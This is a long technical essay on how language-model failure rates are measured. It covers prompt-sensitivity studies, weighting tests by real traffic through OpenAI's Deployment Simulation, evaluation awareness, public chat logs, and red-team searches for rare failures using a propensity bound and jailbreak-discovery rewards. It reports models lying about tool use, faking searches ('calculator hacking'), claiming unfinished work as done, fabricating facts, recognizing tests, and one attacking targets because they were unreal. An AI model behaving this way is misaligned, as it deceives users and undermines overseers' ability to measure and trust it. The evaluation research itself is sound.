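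This is good evidence that a rigid scorer can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is, but it doesn't show how much of the 76-point difference from 2023 came from scoring, since Hua and colleagues used other models and templates. Their human check also shows more instability than their conclusion suggests. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Correctness changed with the template on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of the very hard science questions. On the other 73% of all the questions, the answers to each question were all correct or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. An average over many questions can stay the same while results on individual questions change, because the gains and losses cancel. An investigator who wants to know about one request after an incident therefore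 can't rely on a stable average.

A language-model judge may itself be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions and had it score four models of similar ability on how well they followed instructions. The ranking of the four changed in 36% of the versions. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it was given the correct answer, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge made almost no difference. Judging whether a response is harmful is closer to the task Polo and colleagues set, since there is usually no answer key.

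### Rewording compared with rerunning

Even with a perfect scorer, two wordings can give different results by luck. To isolate the effect of wording, an investigator needs to compare how often different wordings give different results with how often repeated runs of the same wording do, which depends on the seed and temperature. Ran, Ma and colleagues made this comparison in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026). They used language models to help write five paraphrases of each of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, keeping every number the same. The tested model had to write a program that computed the answer, and a fixed rule compared the program's output with the correct value. This method avoids most of the trouble with scoring written answers.

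They tested nine models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, giving 16 configurations. A problem counted as solved in its original wording if the model got it right in at least two of three runs, and in its reworded form if the model solved at least three of the five paraphrases. The table gives four of the configurations. "Mixed" means that a model solved some but not all of the paraphrases, or got the original right in some but not all of the three runs.

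| Configuration | Solved, original | Solved, reworded | Mixed over five paraphrases | Mixed over three reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 98.6% | 96.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 96.3% | 95.6% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 82.6% | 86.2% | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no reasoning | 67.4% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 35.6% |

Ran and colleagues found no statistically significant change in accuracy for any of the 16 configurations after correcting for the number of tests. Across these configurations, mixed results were 0.9 to 1.5 times as common over paraphrases as over reruns, and they conclude that rewording has about as much effect as ordinary randomness.

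The comparison isn't quite like for like, because five attempts have more chances to disagree than three. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time whatever the wording, three runs give mixed results 27% of the time and five give them 41% of the time, so luck alone makes mixed results 1.5 times as common with five runs. That would make the case against a wording effect even stronger. But Ran and colleagues say their results for each problem are majority votes over three runs. If they also took such a vote for every paraphrase, luck would produce mixed results only 13% of the time, and part of the disagreement they saw would have to come from the wording. The study rules out a large average effect on these problems more firmly than it does an effect on particular problems.

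Ran and colleagues also tested four models with instructions to return only code, instead of letting them reason first. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points for the three stronger models, but fell from 63.4% to 52.7% for the small Qwen model. The small model did worse because it more often wrote programs that wouldn't run, not because it knew less physics. These programs typically left out default values that the instructions asked for.

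*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), also published in August, tests a wider range of changes on simpler material. Golsefid had a language model generate seven kinds of variants of 100 grade-school math problems, most kinds at increasing levels of severity, and kept the 4,473 variants that passed automatic checks. Six kinds don't change the correct answer: paraphrases, typing errors, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model should say that it is. Golsefid counted a model as collapsing when its accuracy at some level of severity fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

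None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing or changes of format. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini collapsed under typing errors, and GPT-4o-mini collapsed under irrelevant sentences and padding. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled all of these changes. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions. Golsefid groups these instructions with the changes that preserve meaning, because the math problem and its answer stay the same. But a sentence telling the model to disregard the problem is a new request. Including such sentences among the paraphrases would make the reported failure rate much higher.

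The 80% threshold is also too coarse for rare failures. o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right, so its failure rate could have risen from 2% to 21% without counting as a collapse. Its actual accuracy on paraphrases, weighted toward the most heavily changed ones, was 96.5%.

A clinical study from June 2026 is more pessimistic, but its evidence is weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions for each type of change. The models gave valid responses to 98% to 99% of the original questions, about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and 93% to 95% when the sentence structure changed. Alkaeed concludes that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful advice, and shows one case in which restructuring a question changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease, which was correct, to fluid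 on the lungs. The study doesn't report how often such errors occurred, and a fall of five points on 100 questions is about five answers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are also several generations old.

Given these studies, harmless rewording is unlikely to have a large effect on a strong model's average accuracy when questions have one checkable answer. Weaker models still have trouble, mostly with typos, extra text and output rules rather than paraphrases. The best evidence for strong models comes from Ran and colleagues, who used problems from only one field of science.

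### From wrong answers to harmful ones

These results carry over only in part to harmful responses and to refusals of harmless requests, but the methods transfer well. A study of refusals under rewording needs a scorer that detects refusals in any form and doesn't count a response as a refusal if it apologizes and then gives the dangerous instructions. It also needs reruns of the original wording for comparison. In Larsen's tests of small open models, many harmful requests got different labels when the same wording was rerun. A researcher who ran each paraphrase only once would have mistaken much of that variation for prompt sensitivity.

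The reassuring numbers apply less well to serious failures, because these are rare and accuracy tests are too small to detect changes in rare events. In the results for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the share of unsolved problems went from 1.4% to 3.2%. That may well be chance, and two points of accuracy seem unimportant, but it would be serious if a harmful response became more than twice as common. In the statistical model behind PromptEval, a wording that shifts the odds enough to raise a 50% probability to 73% would raise a probability of 0.1% to 0.27%. The second change nearly triples the failure rate, but nobody would notice it on a test with a few hundred questions.

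Free-form responses also behave differently from answers to exam questions. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured this on eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 60 variants of each prompt. Their index takes the response yⱼ that a model gave to one variant xⱼ and asks how much its probability changes when another variant xᵢ replaces the original. For each pair of variants they compute

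|log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the response, and then average over all the pairs. On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had a larger effect than paraphrasing or spelling errors in all eight models. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect in six of the eight. For the chat version of Llama 2, the index for paraphrases was 0.135 on multiple-choice questions and 0.66 on open-ended requests. A value of 0.66 means that a paraphrase typically changed the probability of the response by a factor of about two per token.

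In all four pairs of models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests than the version without that training. Developers release the trained versions to the public, so this is a reason for caution about applying multiple-choice results to chatbots. The index measures changes in text rather than in outcome, so it would count two polite refusals in different words as different responses. The finding is therefore not direct evidence about safety. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

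Most importantly, rewording a question can change the right response to a person, even though rewording a math problem can't change its right answer. "How much of this medicine is too much?" and "How much of this medicine would kill someone?" have nearly the same factual answer. A model that answers the first but responds to the second with a careful question would be inconsistent on an accuracy test, yet it may be behaving as its developer intended.

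### Checking that two prompts mean the same

An investigator who averages over paraphrases must first decide what counts as a paraphrase. Chatterjee and colleagues treat two prompts as equivalent if someone designed them to get responses "based on the same underlying goal, intent or meaning". But two prompts can match on one of these and differ on another, as the two questions about medicine do. The definition also depends on what the prompt writer had in mind, which nobody can tell from the text.

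Researchers therefore use substitutes they can check. The safest is to keep the request fixed and change only the text around it, as Hua and colleagues did, but this doesn't cover users who phrase the request itself differently. Ran and colleagues let the wording of the problem change but required every number to stay the same. That check works for physics problems but is of little use for requests without numbers.

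Another common check turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Alkaeed used this method and acknowledged that it can miss negation, timing and disease stage, any of which can reverse the right medical advice. Texts that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words and can get a high similarity score. The method also accepted "stethoscope", an instrument, as a replacement for "auscultation", the act of listening to the body.

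Golsefid had a language model judge whether each paraphrase entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the paraphrase is. The test runs in only one direction, so a paraphrase can add content and still pass. "The server is down and my boss is furious" entails "the server is down", but it also puts the reader under pressure. Requiring each text to entail the other would rule out such additions. Golsefid used a second language model to judge whether paraphrases kept the content and answer intact, but didn't compare its judgments with those of human readers and recommends that future work do so.

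Moving a word can also change the urgency of a sentence. One of Alkaeed's examples of a harmless rewording changes "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" to "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy." In the original, "immediately" describes when treatment should start. In the new version, read literally, it describes when the physician makes the recommendation, so the treatment could wait. Most readers would probably understand both sentences the same way, but a strict reader would not.

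Tone is harder still, because it can change while every fact and instruction stays the same. Alkaeed's review of earlier work cites Salinas and Morstatter (2024), who found that adding a polite phrase or extra white space could change models' answers on classification tasks. Any such change is an error when the question has a fixed answer, but it may not be when an agent has power to act. "Please clear out the old backups when you get a chance" and "Clear out the old backups now, we're out of space" ask for the same action, but the second gives the agent a reason to hurry. If the agent deletes a file somebody needed after the second message but not after the first, one investigator will call it a failure caused by wording and another will say that the situation was different. No test of equivalent meaning can settle that disagreement, but the investigator can at least report results for calm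 and urgent versions separately instead of averaging them.

Even a perfect test would decide only which wordings belong in the pool, not how much each should count. Language models wrote the paraphrases in most of these studies, and they tend to write tidy prose. Ran and colleagues think DeepSeek V4 Pro solved more problems after rewording because the paraphrases were cleaner than the textbooks they came from. Real users misspell words, leave out details and change their minds mid-sentence. When Golsefid added typing errors, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 72% to 47%. Averaging equally over a generated pool weights each style of writing by how often the generator produced it, which may be very different from how often users write that way.

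## The view that prompts should be weighted by real use

An investigator who wants to weight each wording by how often people write it can take the weights from a log of real conversations, which also records the rest of the input. On this view, the prompt neighborhood is the deployment distribution, and the weight w(x) is input x's share of traffic.

The argument for weighting prompts by real use is that the resulting rate reflects the failures people actually experience. If a model gives N responses in a month and has a failure rate of R over real use, the expected number of failures is N × R. Failure rates over other sets of inputs generally can't be used this way. In the invented example with groups A, B and C, only the rate over all conversations, about 0.1%, gives the 985 failures when multiplied by a million. A developer needs this kind of rate to decide whether a new model will cause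 more trouble than the old one. The investigator also has less room to influence the result, because users determine how common each request is.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers had this idea long before language models. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, used the term "operational profile" for a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended dividing development effort among a program's functions according to their use. In lecture slides on software reliability, Briand (2010) summarizes Musa's profile as the set of a system's operations and their probabilities of occurrence. Testers pick test cases at random according to those probabilities. Briand's reason is that reliability is only meaningful for a specified environment, so a test supports claims about real use only if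 its conditions resemble those of real use.

Suppose 70% of the requests to a cash machine are withdrawals, 25% are balance checks and 5% are transfers. The machine fails on one withdrawal in 10,000, one transfer in 100 and no balance checks. Its failure rate in use is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.06%. A tester who tried each operation equally often would report 0.34%, nearly six times as much, because transfers would make up a third of the test.

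An engineer can list the few operations of a cash machine, but a language model accepts any text, and one operation such as "write an email" covers inputs with very different failure probabilities. *Operational profiles*, a university course handout, defines an operational profile in a way that fits language models better, as a probability distribution over the entire input space that best represents how inputs will arise during the software's lifetime. Nobody could write that distribution down for a chatbot, but an investigator can sample from it by picking conversations at random from a log. Common kinds of request then turn up often in the sample, so a plain average over the sample estimates R. However, the log leaves out future use, which the definition includes.

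### Reweighting a benchmark

Most published scores for language models are plain averages over a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Nobody chose those questions in proportion to real use. To test how much this matters, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, recalculated the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four benchmarks, using 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions.

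On the three benchmarks with right and wrong answers, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings. On the fourth benchmark, where models summarize news stories, scores moved by 3% at most and the ranking almost never changed. Ailem and colleagues also grouped prompts that the models tended to get right or wrong together, and changed the weights within those groups. Some models then moved as many as five places in the ranking.

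Random weights are a mild test because the changes mostly cancel. If a model gets 60% of 1,200 questions right, weights drawn this way move its score by a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. Real use differs from a benchmark systematically, which can change the score much more. Ailem and colleagues found that models failed several ANLI prompts because they could not do arithmetic. A benchmark with many such prompts would underrate a model for people who never ask it to do arithmetic. Ailem and colleagues conclude that the right distribution of prompts depends on the application.

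A benchmark score can also measure two different things even when every prompt has the same weight. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *New Report* (2026), which announces a publication called AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark is treated as a sample.

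The two estimates are usually about the same, but generalized accuracy is less certain. For m questions run n times each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is V/m + N/(mn), which is the formula for paraphrases with questions in place of wordings. For benchmark accuracy the V/m term disappears, because the questions are fixed and only the responses vary. Suppose a model averages 80% on 200 questions with five runs each, and its chance of success has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. The standard error is then about 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.3 points for generalized accuracy. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

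Generalized accuracy measures accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it still isn't accuracy in real use. GPQA-Diamond, one of the three benchmarks, consists of very hard science questions. The wider population it represents is also hard science questions, which make up a small part of what people ask a chatbot. Better statistics can show how well a sample represents that population, but not whether it is the population that matters, which requires data on use.

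### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI has the data on use for its own products. In June 2026 it published a method called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts a new model's failure rates from conversations that people had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
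2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a scorer for each kind of misbehavior and record how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same scorers to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

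In the report's notation, the forecast for candidate model X from conversations with current model Y is

Σ w_Y(x) p_X(x)

The method takes its weights from the old model's traffic and its failure probabilities from the new model. People may use the new model differently, so the true rate after release is Σ w_X(x) p_X(x), where the weights w_X come from the new model's own traffic. The method usually runs each prefix only once, which is an efficient way to estimate an average, as with paraphrases.

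Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 scored only the final response in each conversation.

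The simulation covers one response at a time, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers only disallowed content. Over three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, Deployment Simulation was right in all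 four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

These numbers are small, and the gap is partly due to one category, extremism. No model produced extremist content on the Challenging Prompts, so they predicted no change for all three releases, which was counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14, so neither did much better than chance.

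Challenging Prompts are even less useful as a guide to how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.039% of its real responses, about 150 times less often. The prompts can also underestimate the rate. GPT-5.4 gave no bad responses to the prompts about non-violent crime, but it helped with such crimes in about 11 of every 100,000 real responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average traffic.

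Deployment Simulation gives rates directly. The table shows some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses, next to the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
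| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

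A much cheaper method is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that Deployment Simulation would beat it, and the results didn't support them. They scored each forecast p against the K failures found in N real responses by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Deployment Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. A few common failures dominate this average. If fabricated facts were left out, it would favor Deployment Simulation, and if lying about tools were left out, it would favor the old rates by more.

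Deployment Simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when little else has changed. A developer can't use the difference to decide which forecast to trust, because nobody knows before release which categories will change. Still, a developer mainly wants a test before release to warn of increases, which the old rate can never do.

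Williams and colleagues also made some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the real results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made their own method look less impressive. In the final analysis, their method beat estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. They say this result shouldn't count as confirmation of their prediction, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

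### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, which changes the weights, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, which changes the failure probabilities. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own real conversations. This made the weights correct, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation or from chance. They then compared this run with the original forecast, which used prefixes from GPT-5.2, to see the effect of the weights.

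The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation was off mainly because the software they used to sample responses differed from the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

Tools are a harder problem, as in reruns of an incident, because files and web pages change. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, as AISI did. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

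To measure realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. In September, OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of this kind, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from inside OpenAI, so the result describes the model's behavior with the company's staff, not with the public.

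### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Another advantage of real prompts over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. The rate can also be too high. In AISI's exercises, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the fact that its targets weren't real as a reason for attacking them.

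Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. First, they showed a fresh copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they searched the same reasoning for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how the model is overseen. The last column of the table covers tests designed to catch a model deceiving people or sabotaging work.

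| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Tests for deception and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The first measure shows whether the model can recognize a test when asked, but the model may not have been thinking about tests while it answered. Some cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

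Ordinary tests of ability were nearly as easy for the model to recognize. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group as tests, including math problems and coding tasks. However, its reasoning during these tests never mentioned an alignment test, so recognizing a test is different from suspecting that it measures alignment.

The match between real and simulated traffic is good evidence that replaying conversations doesn't itself reveal the test to the model, but it isn't evidence that models treat every dangerous situation as real. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked whether the situations that make a model mention tests are also the ones that matter most for safety. Someone replied that such mentions tend to follow tool errors and other surprises, such as a file having changed since the model last read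 it. If models are most likely to treat a situation as a test when something unusual happens, and unusual events also cause many of the serious failures, an average of 5% over all conversations is a poor guide to the cases that matter.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Few people outside OpenAI can use its conversations, so researchers there also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 of these conversations, removed the last response from each and had five newer OpenAI models write a new one. They then compared the failure rates of the new responses with the rates in each model's real traffic.

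The old WildChat conversations worked better than expected. The real failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and estimates from WildChat usually distinguished common failures from rare ones. But the estimates were rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private data on three of the models. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. Using WildChat to predict which of two models was better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

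An outsider can therefore use public conversations to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary chat, and perhaps to notice a large difference between models. Sheahan and Carroll found that calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat test of GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although no model had behaved that way when people wrote the original conversations. Old prompts can still reveal this kind of failure because it comes from the model being tested.

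Six of the 19 kinds of misbehavior in the study, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done, depend most on agents using tools or working on longer tasks. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello.

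Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's scorer used to judge kinds of misbehavior other than disallowed content. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their test without showing the scorer this reasoning, the average error for these kinds rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

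Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that everyday failures predict serious ones or, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary weaknesses such as false claims or poor refusals. They acknowledge that their judge might favor OpenAI's models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

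If a company doesn't publish its real rates, only the company can check an estimate made from WildChat. The study shows how large the errors were for five OpenAI models, and WildChat's conversations came from users of older OpenAI models. Errors could be larger for another company's models.

### Failures concentrated in a few users

An average over real use can look reassuring even when a few people suffer most of the harm. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 responses, or about 3,200 in 10 million. The rate would be the same whether 3,200 people each received one of these responses or 32 people each received a hundred. The second case seems much worse, because a person who hears every day that a chatbot is their only true friend may come to believe it.

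Even if every response had the same 0.032% chance of failure, a person who received 3,000 responses in a year would have a 62% chance of at least one failure.

A defender of real-use weights can reply that the developer could use the same log to measure how failures are distributed across users. The developer could report the share of users who met at least one failure in a month, or the failure rate among the most affected 1%. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires linking conversations to people. To protect privacy, Williams and colleagues removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts before their analysis, and they report rates per response. A developer would have to count failures per user before removing the identifiers.

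Real use doesn't completely determine the weights. If every response counts equally, a person who receives 1,000 responses counts as much as 100 people who receive ten each. Counting every person equally gives another rate from the same log. An investigator who cares about severity could multiply each failure by an estimate of its harm, c(x), and report Σ w(x) p(x) c(x). While w(x) can be calculated from the log, the investigator still has to decide how much worse one failure is than another.

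### New uses and private data

Conversations with an old model can't include uses that only a new model makes possible. Williams and colleagues mention new tools, world events and changes of season as reasons past traffic might mislead. A replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies, so the new model continues a history it might never have produced itself.

Their separation of errors is a partial answer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in traffic caused less error than flaws in the simulation did, at least for the largest errors. WildChat's moderate success with conversations two or three years old also suggests that old traffic can remain useful. But the models in both studies were mostly used for chat, and Williams and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence about a sudden change in what models can do. A chatbot's old logs would be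 a poor guide to its behavior once it has access to users' bank accounts.

Traffic changes even when the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehavior, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts. A published rate over real use should include dates, because the same model can have a different rate a month later.

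The objection that the developer controls the data is harder to answer. OpenAI chose which conversations counted as real use in this study. It left out business accounts, its coding product, companies that build on its models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow their data to help improve the models. It had good privacy and engineering reasons for this, but the resulting rate covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and a less careful developer could leave out the part with the most failures.

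Registering forecasts publicly before release makes this harder, because outsiders can see whether the developer later changed its categories or scorers. But they still have to trust the developer's measurement of what happened after release. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies help build public sets of conversations, with users' consent, and check them against private data. Independent auditors with access to the logs could go further by drawing the sample themselves.

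### Rare failures in large samples

A random sample of real use contains mostly harmless conversations, so it is an inefficient way to look for rare disasters. OpenAI says its method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a product that handles a billion would produce about 100 failures. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including even one, and the developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance.

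Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic search would notice a new kind of misbehavior if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. They calculated that in about 700,000 conversations, the search could reliably find only kinds that occur in at least 0.003% of responses, or about 20 expected cases. The search found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but rarer kinds could have been present. The only new kind they know of from that period was calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. A simulation would have revealed it before release, but it was common enough to be an easy test.

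Investigators can sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it, as Williams and colleagues propose for future work. With groups A, B and C from the invented example, an investigator could run 1,000 conversations from each group and weight the three results by the groups' shares of real use, which are 0.1%, 4.9% and 95%. This estimates the same overall rate as 3,000 conversations chosen at random, but with a standard error about 40% smaller.

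To do this, the investigator has to know which conversations are risky. In the example, group A was easy to identify because an incident had already happened there. Before the first incident, nobody knows that group A exists, so the investigator has to search for it.

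## The view that failures should be searched for across a wide range of prompts

A random sample will usually miss a rare kind of dangerous prompt, but users of a popular model will eventually send one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day.

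This is the case for elicitation, the search for inputs with a high failure probability p(x). Testers call it red teaming when they act as attackers. The case is stronger when there are real attackers, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can try hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work. The average failure rate over ordinary prompts therefore understates that person's chance of success.

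### Three results of a search

A search can prove that a failing input exists by finding one response that people agree is a failure. The investigator can then rerun that input to measure its failure rate. Measuring the failure rate over a category of inputs described in words requires new inputs from that category, not reruns of the one that failed.

A model's failure rate on one prompt can be far from its failure rate on similar prompts. In a hypothetical search, an investigator runs 50,000 medical questions once each and gets one dangerous answer, to a question about a missed dose. This proves that the model can give such an answer. The investigator reruns that question 200 times and the model fails 60 times, so p(x), the failure rate on that question, is about 30%. The investigator then runs 500 new questions about missed doses once each, and the model fails on five, a rate of 1%. Using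 30% as the failure rate for questions about missed doses would therefore give an estimate 30 times too high.

### How the propensity bound guides a search

Rare failures are hard to search for because a long run of harmless responses doesn't show which prompts came closest to failing. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, faced this problem when it used reinforcement learning to train language models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behavior. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had already used such models in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs and adjusts it to produce more of them. If the behavior appears once in a million responses, almost every prompt goes unrewarded and the prompt-writing model learns nothing from it.

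Transluce's solution in 2025 was the propensity bound (PRBO). *3b1b Talent*, a page on the website of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses match a plain-language description of a behavior. Computing it requires a second model, called the proposal model, that shows the behavior much more readily than the model being tested.

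The idea is easiest to follow if the proposal model produces only failures. For a prompt x, it writes a response y with probability q(y | x). The investigator then computes P(y | x), the probability that the tested model would write the same response. Averaged over the proposal model's responses, the ratio P(y | x) / q(y | x) can't be larger than p(x). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

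log p(x) ≥ average of [log P(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

For example, a tested model might give two harmful responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 0.1%, so that p(x) is 0.2%. If the proposal model writes each of them half the time, the bound is also 0.2%. If it writes one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the bound falls to 0.14%, which is still valid but looser. Sampling from the tested model directly would take about 500 attempts on average to produce one failure.

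The full version also gives credit for how clearly a response shows the behavior. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward as

λS(x, y) + log P(y | x) − log q(y | x)

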